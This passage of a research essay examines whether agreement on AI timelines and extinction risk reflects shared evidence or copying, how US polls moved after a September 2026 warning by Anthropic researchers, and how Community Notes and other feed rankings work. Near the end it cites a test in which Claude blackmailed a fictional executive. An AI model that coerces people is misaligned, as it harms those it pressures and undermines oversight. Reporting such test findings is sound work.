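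These dates are consistent with the Anthropic figures, because AI could make one Nobel-level discovery long before it outperforms all of the top lawyers, accountants and translators. The superforecasters, who did not get onto the panel through a career in AI, gave a slightly earlier date than the experts. This is weak evidence against the idea that people expect powerful AI only because they work among others who do. It is weak because the experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and the superforecasters may have read the experts' forecasts.

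### Forecasts that moved with events

The best argument that forecasters are drawing on shared evidence, rather than on one another, is that their forecasts have changed direction when AI progress did. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts made between 2023 and April 2026 by 13 well-known individuals, the forecasting site Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. The forecasts are for roughly the same event, when AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

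From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025 several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The FutureSearch writer links this last shift to rapid progress at Anthropic.

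Copying alone can't easily explain these reversals. If people only imitated each other, their estimates would settle near some date and stay there. Something from outside must have led at least a few of them to change their estimates, and new AI systems are the obvious candidate.

Some forecasters also show how they get from evidence to dates. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, AI Futures, estimates when AI will be able to automate coding. It combines three approaches, based on how long a task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI revenue. Each author decides how much weight to give each approach. The group also checked AI 2027, its widely read scenario from 2025, against actual progress, which it would not need to do if it were merely repeating what others said. It found that progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario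 predicted. At that pace, something AI 2027 expected to take two years would take 27 to 34 months.

Still, a few leading forecasters could have changed their estimates in response to evidence, and the others could have copied them. The leading forecasters do read each other's work. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion, and all three are on FutureSearch's chart. Discussing a draft helps catch mistakes, but it also means the conclusions are no longer independent of the people who discussed it.

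Even forecasters who never copy one another can rely on the same evidence. If ten people each study the same graph of AI progress and conclude that human-level AI will arrive in 2031, their agreement shows that they read the graph the same way. If the graph is misleading, all ten are wrong. A reader who counts them as ten sources makes the same mistake as the researcher who counted one report five times.

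The FutureSearch writer felt able to guess which way they would next revise their forecast, and saw this as another warning sign. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to do that. If she now says 2033 but expects to say 2031 by the summer, she already has a reason to say 2031. Predictable revisions could mean that people are moving gradually towards the views of those around them, but they could also mean that people react too slowly to evidence.

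A group's forecast can also change because its membership does. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast for human-level AI was 50 years away in 2020 and has since fallen dramatically, despite rising by two years in the latest year covered. But 80,000 Hours warns that Metaculus forecasters are not a typical group. If people who expect human-level AI soon joined the site after 2020, the median would have fallen even if no existing member had changed their mind.

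Social media can affect who takes part in forecasting surveys. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most of the 421 forecasters came through a newsletter and posts on X. They tended to have fairly short timelines and to think the risk of an AI catastrophe was high. The invitation could have attracted people who already held these views, so their agreement is weak evidence of how social media affected their beliefs.

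### The same facts and different theories

If evidence drives estimates, people who accept the same facts should move towards the same conclusions. This seems partly true of timelines, but often isn't true of catastrophic risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. Language models split each guest's argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, values and definitions. When a guest left a premise unstated, the models inferred it from the rest of the argument.

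The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. They counted only basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if all the others were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
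| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect. Current facts caused only half as much disagreement as one would expect from how often guests mentioned them, and values also caused less than expected. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure.

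The sample is narrow, since one interviewer chose all the guests, and people may give reasons in public that aren't the ones that persuaded them. The language models could also have overlooked conflicts over values that nobody stated. But Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project that also traced experts' disagreement about AI risk mostly to forecasts and theories of cause and effect. The opposing experts in that project discussed the risk for months, but their views barely converged.

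Shared evidence explains agreement on timelines better than agreement on P(doom). Researchers can see from a new model that AI has advanced faster than expected, but LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree about what that means for human survival. If several researchers give a P(doom) of about 30%, they probably share a theory about what advanced AI will do, and facts about today's systems don't settle which theory is right. Each researcher could have arrived at the shared theory alone or learned it from the others.

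Twelve of the podcast's pessimists argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. A listener can't tell from this whether they reached the idea separately or repeated one person's argument. Their agreement is some evidence for the argument either way, because each speaker presumably found it convincing, but it is weaker evidence if they all learned it from the same essay.

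### Telling shared evidence from copying

Exact dates for forecast revisions would help show whether researchers are responding to evidence or copying one another. People responding to evidence should revise soon after a major release, whether or not they follow each other, while copying should lead a few people to revise first and their followers later. FutureSearch's chart can't show who revised first because it rounds the forecasts to four dates.

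The spread of forecasts is another clue to whether researchers copy each other. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2030, 2036 and 2045. News of progress might make all three dates earlier but leave them far apart, whereas copying would bring them close together. Very strong evidence could also bring them together, so this test works best after small pieces of news.

Shared mistakes may be better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because people working independently are less likely to make the same unusual error. Researchers could use forecasts like those that Epoch AI scored to check whether people who follow each other on X made the same unusual errors. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will provide another test. Amodei has defined "powerful AI" in some detail, including the ability to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch,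 so researchers can check which parts of the prediction come true. They could then ask the people who repeated it how they arrived at the date.

To check for copying, researchers also need to know who read what. Volunteers could install a browser extension, as participants did in the X feed experiments, to record which forecasts appear on their screens. After a prominent forecaster announces a new date, researchers could compare people who saw the post with similar people who didn't. This wouldn't fully account for homophily, because people who follow a forecaster may already think like her. The browser records would also miss conversations at work.

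A randomized experiment could measure deference directly. A commenter on Clarke's post suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's and then asking again. Researchers could randomly show half the participants a respected forecaster's date of 2029 and the other half an equally respected forecaster's date of 2040, without either forecaster's reasons. If the two groups' average answers were then three years apart, compared with 11 years between the forecasts, participants would have given the date they saw a weight of about 27% (3 / 11). Researchers could also show some participants the forecaster's reasons, to measure how much the reasons add to the influence of the forecaster's name.

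The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would be a good group for this experiment. In its first three surveys, panellists spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Those explanations could show which reports and people the panellists relied on. In 2026 the institute began repeating questions from 2025, so researchers can now track how answers change. The experiment would show how people respond to a new estimate, but not how much of their existing agreement came from deference.

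AI companies could study this by surveying their own staff. If Anthropic surveyed new employees on their first day, any gap between their estimates and those of similar engineers elsewhere would mostly reflect who joins the company. A second survey a year later would show how working there had changed their estimates. To separate the effect of inside knowledge from social reinforcement, the company could compare employees who work with unreleased models with colleagues who share their offices and chat channels but never see those models. If both groups' timelines shortened equally, social reinforcement would be the more likely cause, unless the people with access had told the others what they had seen.

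## Did a viral warning change what the public believes?

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned on X that AI could kill everyone, and within a week pollsters were asking Americans whether they agreed. Their polls asked about AI directly, unlike most of the experiments on ranking and networks. But none of the polls was an experiment, and few repeated a question from before the warnings.

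### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had helped train models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He accused them of "gambling with our lives". His resignation thread had over 100 million views by Axios' count.

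The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him up. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios reported the same estimate without naming Hubinger, and said the two posts had started a "ferocious news cycle".

The Guardian published an analysis of the warnings on 9 September, and the BBC interviewed Coxon on Saturday 12 September. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed it, according to SmarterArticles.

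SmarterArticles reports that when a journalist asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any" and said his concern was that America might fail to win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising the alarm, and soon afterwards he called fears of extinction a hoax. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon posted anything.

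By the time the first big American poll began on 13 September, respondents might have read Coxon's thread, watched a news report about it, heard that the heads of the AI companies agreed, or heard Trump say they were wrong. Any of these could have caused a change in the polls.

### Why 53% and 63% don't add up to a ten-point rise

The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity (17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one). Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

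In October 2025, YouGov had asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles cites both polls and concludes that belief "rose on cue" after the September warnings.

Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show a ten-point rise, because the pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer choices. Suppose a woman agrees with Hubinger and puts the chance of extinction at 12%. If YouGov asks her whether extinction is likely, she will probably say no. If Politico's pollsters ask her how large the risk is, she may well say moderate or even significant. She would count as unworried in October and worried in September without having changed her mind.

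The choice of cut-off matters just as much. Leaving out people who answered "moderate" reduces Politico's figure to 37%, which is 16 points lower than YouGov's. Someone could use that difference to argue that the warnings had reassured people, and the argument would be no less valid than one based on the ten-point rise.

Two other polls show how much wording matters. YouGov (2026) asked about concern in the spring, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about it in September with a milder description of the danger.

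| Poll | When | What it asked US adults about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% somewhat or very concerned |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
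| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Much of the variation in these figures probably comes from the questions, rather than from a trend in which fear fell by eight points over the winter, rose by 18 by mid-September, and rose by another ten in the two weeks after that. Something that could "potentially threaten" survival is easier to worry about than the end of the human race. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can use it to mean that extinction would be terrible or that they expect it to happen.

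On 10 September, the British pollster YouGov used yet another wording, asking whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Two people who both put the chance at 5% could easily give opposite answers.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Comparing answers to identically worded questions avoids this problem. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. A second YouGov (2023) survey repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result for the same wording from late 2024.

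| When | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The share of Americans who worried about extinction ended up almost exactly where it had started after three years in which AI improved enormously. In between, it seems to have fallen by ten points and then risen by nine, without any single warning as famous as Coxon's. So even a real rise of several points in September 2026 might have been an ordinary swing. A poll of 1,100 people also has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is over 5.

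In a longer Pew Research Center (2026) series on general concern, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey. Between that survey and the August 2023 one, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures can't show which event mattered more, but they show that concern about AI can rise quickly and stay high for years.

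Quinnipiac's polling provides the clearest comparison across the September episode. In March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. If the warnings had made people more pessimistic about AI in general, that share should have risen. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as filing taxes, so the result does not rule out a change in beliefs about catastrophe.

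By contrast, YouGov's surveys point to rising concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, describes the rise as rapid in its title. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. Together with Quinnipiac's result, this suggests that people came to see AI's risks as more serious without changing what they expected from it in their own lives.

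It is even harder to tell whether any change lasted. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported on 7 October, a month after the thread. Most US voters in it thought the government wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulation. The thread can't have caused the majority for regulation, because five months earlier, in YouGov's spring survey, 75% of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI.

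### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The overall figures don't show what looks like a large change among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest survey, from 2026. Liberals went from slightly less worried than conservatives to 17 points more worried, so polarization on this question has grown.

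The headline figures don't include survey dates, so it's unclear whether the responses were collected before or after Coxon's thread. Other surveys can help show when the gap appeared, although each used a different question.

| When | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 points |
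| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Feels "concerned" about advances in AI | 54% of Democrats | 45% of Republicans | 9 points |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Sees at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | Says the risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 points |

The first row, from a YouGov survey, shows a gap about six months before the warnings. That gap was probably quite new. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". That same month, the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

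The partisan gap in Politico's poll, taken days after the thread, was about as wide as the gaps in the spring. This is evidence against the idea that the September warnings divided the parties over extinction. The 24-point gap a few days later is more likely due to the question than to the parties quickly moving apart. That question covered all of AI's risks, including those to jobs and privacy, and "very serious" is a higher bar than "moderate".

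Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in 2020, in a research agenda known as ARCHES, that existential risk from AI could become politicized. That has begun to happen, but it hasn't gone far. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that Republicans and Democrats differed by 73 points on whether Trump was doing a good job as president. They differed by only 7 points on whether to put safety or innovation first in AI, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing safety.

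### Separate platforms or cues from leaders?

If liberals and conservatives now get their AI news from different platforms, that might explain why their worries have diverged. There is some evidence that they do. Serlin and Yorgason found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to leave Twitter after Musk bought it.

But liberals' concern rose by 19 points, when this kind of sorting should have lowered it. Brooks and Dupuis found that people on Bluesky mostly ridiculed worries about catastrophe, whereas some Truth Social users took superintelligence seriously. Liberals who moved to Bluesky should therefore have become less worried about extinction, and those who stopped reading X should have seen fewer warnings from AI researchers.

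Bluesky is also too small to explain much of the rise. It has at most about 2 million daily users. If all of them were American liberals, and liberals make up 30% of about 267 million US adults, they would be only 2.5% of liberals. Even if Bluesky changed all of their minds, that would account for less than a seventh of the rise.

Cues from political leaders fit the direction of the change better. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, while Trump denies there is anything to fear. Voters who know little about AI but trust one of these men can easily choose an answer by following him. These cues also explain why liberals' concern rose while conservatives' stayed flat.

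The timing fits this explanation less well, because Trump's September remarks can't have produced a gap that already existed in the spring, although earlier signals from politicians might have. The remarks also didn't seem to have a large immediate effect on his supporters. Two to four days after he said he had no concerns about extinction, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk of it, and they were as likely as Harris voters to call it almost certain.

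Many Republicans may not have known Trump's position. *Trump and AI* found that only 42% of Republicans thought he cared more about innovation than safety, while 28% thought the opposite and 30% weren't sure. When asked whether they approved of his AI policy, 42% had no opinion. They were also getting mixed messages, because Musk, who is popular on the right, had just endorsed a slowdown. If Trump keeps calling the risk a hoax, many more Republicans will presumably learn his position, and the partisan gap could widen even if nobody reads a new argument.

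A third possibility is that people are gloomier about the future when the other party is in power. This fits both ends of YouGov's series: conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, under Joe Biden, and liberals were much more worried in 2026, under Trump. It also explains why Democrats were more worried than Republicans in early 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. Some respondents surely had AI in mind, but a gap that appears even then may have little to do with what politicians say about AI.

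None of these explanations depends on X. If the gap came mainly from reading X, the people who worry most should also read it most, and the figures by party show no sign of that.

### What experiments on warnings have found

Experiments can test whether a warning about extinction can change someone's mind. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described the harm it is already doing, or emphasized its benefits.

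They were testing a common complaint about people like Coxon and Amodei, that their warnings distract from existing harms. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction gives companies a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She notes that the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

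Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

The September polls are consistent with this. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Three weeks of talk about rogue superintelligence hadn't made it the public's main fear. But Lennard's complaint is partly about what politicians and journalists pay attention to, which a survey experiment can't test. Voters might care about data centres as much as ever while Congress spends its only AI hearing of the month on extinction.

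These experiments make it plausible that the September warnings raised concern about catastrophe, since a few headlines did so in a survey. But they don't show how much concern rose outside a survey. Participants had to look at the headlines, whereas people on X can scroll past a thread. Participants also answered questions soon afterwards, before the effect had time to fade, and they didn't also hear the president call the whole thing a hoax.

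The speaker also matters. The same warning may be more believable from someone who has given up a job than from a company that profits from seeming powerful. In Politico's poll, about half of people thought the AI leaders who issued warnings really believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. That is surprising, given that 74% of people in Quinnipiac University Poll's survey had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps people make an exception when an executive says something that seems to be against his own interests.

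### Belief, priority and action

Even a large rise in the number of people who call extinction likely might not mean much. In an earlier survey, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to cause it, compared with 67% for world war, 62% for an act of God and 44% for AI. If most Americans really expected several of these to wipe out humanity, they would live rather differently. Many people probably choose "somewhat likely" to say that something is frightening, without ever having thought about its probability.

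Asking people about several dangers shows more clearly how extinction ranks among their worries. In YouGov's spring survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. The 57% worried about oversight may interest AI safety researchers most, because many of those researchers expect a catastrophe to begin with a loss of oversight.

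AI was a low political priority for voters before the thread. In a poll of 3,008 voters by the magazine The Argument in late May and early June 2026, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Discussing the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that voters might not care more without a crisis. There was one hint that voters care once AI affects them directly. They opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

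SmarterArticles argues that the September warnings changed beliefs but not behaviour, though its evidence is weaker than it looks. The post notes that AI was not among the 16 worries listed in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but Gallup wrote the list, so AI's absence doesn't show what respondents would have said. The post also cites a London protest that drew only about 300 people. That protest took place in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people reacted to him.

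Frightened people keep using chatbots, but that doesn't prove much either. A teacher who stopped using one to plan her lessons would spend more time planning without reducing the chance of extinction. Investors might be a better group to watch, because they can act on their fears immediately and benefit from doing so. AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, as Lennard mentions. But even investors who thought extinction was absurd would have had reason to sell if they expected the companies to slow down or Congress to regulate them.

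Opinion about policy depends heavily on the options that pollsters offer. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough already and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to carry on. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. Quinnipiac's poll offered slowing down as a separate option, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Some people who appear to support a pause therefore probably want a milder option.

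### How much of any change came from X?

By a rough calculation, the thread itself could have raised the share of US adults who are worried by at most about 2 points, roughly the margin of error of Politico's poll. Its 100 million views came from all over the world and include repeat views. The estimate assumes that 30 million US adults, or about 11%, saw the thread, which is a generous guess, and that it turned one in five of them from unworried to worried, which is more than most persuasion achieves. If concern rose by much more than 2 points, most of the rise must have come from other sources.

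Those other sources got the story from X. If Coxon hadn't posted, Hubinger wouldn't have replied, and the BBC would have had a different guest that Saturday. Amodei might have published his essay anyway, but it would have attracted less attention. If we count these indirect effects, nearly the whole episode was due to X.

To judge whether X's design made the difference, we have to imagine Coxon giving the same statement to a newspaper. A researcher who quits a leading AI company and accuses it of risking everyone's lives is news wherever he says it. The 2023 statement on extinction appeared on a plain website with no ranking algorithm, and journalists around the world covered it. X probably made the story bigger and spread it faster. It also made it easy for a senior colleague to agree publicly a day later, which may have been the most newsworthy part. I would guess that X directly shifted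 public belief by a point or two at most, and that news coverage and well-known leaders account for any other change. Nobody has established how large the total change was, so nobody can calculate X's share of it.

An existing panel survey could have measured any change in public beliefs after the thread. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 US adults about AI in June and July 2026, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in February and March. Comparing the same people's answers over time removes much of the noise from drawing a new sample each round. Both rounds took place before the thread, but a third in late September, with the same questions about extinction, would have shown how many people changed their minds and who they were. A fourth in December would show whether the change lasted.

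Annenberg also split its summer sample into two groups of about 650 and interviewed them roughly three weeks apart. If pollsters assign people to such groups at random and a big story breaks between the two sets of interviews, the difference between the groups' answers estimates the story's effect. With groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so pollsters would need several thousand people to detect the kind of change that seems likely here.

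Neither design separates the effect of X from the effect of news coverage. The press picked up the thread within a day, so there was almost no time when only X users knew about it. Researchers could instead use differences in news coverage. Some local television stations must have led with the warnings that week, while others covered a storm or a football final. If concern rose mostly where stations covered the warnings, whether or not people there used X, television would be the more likely cause.

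To measure the direct effect, X could have hidden the thread from a small, randomly chosen group of users for a few days, then surveyed them and a comparison group who could see it. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group if everyone in the comparison group saw the thread. If only 30% did, it would take nearly 18,000 per group (1,600 / 0.3²), which would be hard for a university but feasible for a platform with 125 million daily users. Users in the group that couldn't see the thread would still have heard about Coxon from the news, so any remaining difference would be the effect of reading him on X.

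Researchers outside the company could run a smaller version of this. They could show people Coxon's words as a post with its view count, as a newspaper article, or as a plain statement, and compare how much each version changed their P(doom). Showing Trump's reply to a random half of each group would test whether a leader's cue can cancel the effect of an expert's warning, and for whom.

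## Can platform design improve judgement about AI?

If platform design affects what people believe about AI, a better design should leave them with better-founded beliefs. Nobody can yet check a P(doom) against the outcome, so researchers have to look for other signs of good judgement. They can test whether people know what current systems can do and whether they can explain the best argument against their own view. They can also check whether about 70% of the events that someone gives a 70% chance of happening within a year do happen.

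Platforms and researchers have tried several redesigns with aims like these, mostly for news and politics.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Engagement ranking adds up reactions regardless of whom they come from. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. According to Mohammadi (2026), the pilot version showed the notes rated most helpful, but contributors tended to favour notes by their own side, so the company switched to bridging.

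Volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then finds the numbers that best predict all these ratings with a single formula, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out. In words, it is

predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software infers raters' leanings only from their past ratings, so it gives similar leanings to people who liked the same notes. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared leaning, and the note's score is the approval left over. X displays a note if its score is at least 0.40, its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

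Suppose the raters form two camps with leanings of +1 and −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.4 for everyone. Two volunteers write notes for the same post about AI.

| | Partisan note | Factual note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the first camp | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average rating from the second camp | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Overall average if the first camp gives 90% of ratings | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Note's leaning | 0.50 | 0.05 |
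| Note's score | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The partisan note would narrowly win a simple vote, but only the factual note scores above 0.40. In practice, the factual note would also need enough ratings, because the software pulls scores towards zero when ratings are few. Laprevotte estimates that this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero, so the factual note would need about 72 real ratings to reach 0.40.

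How well Community Notes works for AI depends heavily on which disagreement its software has learned. X gives each rater a single leaning to avoid fitting noise, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Because the site carries so much American politics, that leaning probably reflects left and right. But large majorities of both parties would put safety before innovation in AI, so a note could please both parties and still anger one camp in the AI debate. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version of the model with a second axis of disagreement, but a model fitted only to ratings of posts about AI would address the problem more directly.

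Bridging also favours posts that both camps agree with, and those posts may be wrong. If only one camp is right about the danger of AI, a post that gives the right answer will score badly. The method is better suited to factual corrections that both camps would accept than to settling whether superintelligence would kill us.

### What Community Notes achieve

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a post gets 46.1% fewer reposts after a note appears, but only 11.6% fewer over its whole lifetime. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears. This could explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading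 tweets.

Notes also affect the people who write the posts. The University of Rochester reports that users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only a private note. But corrected users don't seem to become more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 posts that had displayed notes with 28,886 similar posts whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable drop in later misleading posts.

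Notes are slow because volunteers have to write and then rate them. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. Laprevotte puts the average wait for a published note on any subject at 26 hours, and only 9% of notes are published. The press covered the September 2026 resignation thread within a day, so a typical note on it would have appeared at about the same time as the news coverage.

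AI has sped up the writing of Community Notes on X. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones appear by rating them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers helped raise the number of helpful notes per day by 86% in about a year. The researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company, and in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that volunteers rated helpful enough to display.

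Rating is therefore the remaining bottleneck. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind at least five notes that X has already published. When applied to 857,256 past notes, the rule published 35,945 that X had not. But the notes that X did publish would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. The rule was also easier to manipulate in one respect, because five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's own system.

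Even with AI note writers, most posts that users question get no note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a note, and 84.4% had no note, displayed or hidden. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI model agreed with most of the verdicts in a sample.

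X never displays notes that confirm a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them for the posts in this study. This makes notes less useful for posts about AI, where true reports can sound invented. If someone posts that Claude blackmailed a real engineer, a note can explain that the engineer was a fictional executive in a test. But X won't display a note confirming an accurate description of the test, even if readers don't believe it.

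### Forecasts

Suppose volunteers want to add a note to the machine-learning researcher's post, "Human-level AI by 2030. I put the chance that it kills most of us at 20%." AI writers that submit notes to X must label the post as misleading or not and link to a source. No source can show that the 20% is wrong, and the researcher has truthfully said what they think.

A note that offered a different forecast would probably fail too. According to Miller and colleagues, AI writers have to pass a filter that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims and avoids giving an opinion. Raters can also mark any note as "opinion or speculation", as one contributor pointed out in a note kept by Birdwatch Archive (2025).

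Volunteers can still correct the facts around a forecast. If the researcher had written "Experts agree that AI will beat us at every desk job by 2030", they could add a note linking to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median expert said 2050. They could also note that a forecaster quoted in a post has since changed her date. Readers would know more about what experts think but would still have to judge the 20% for themselves.

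### Five better feeds

Platforms can also use bridging to rank a whole feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension changed their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
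|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
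| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

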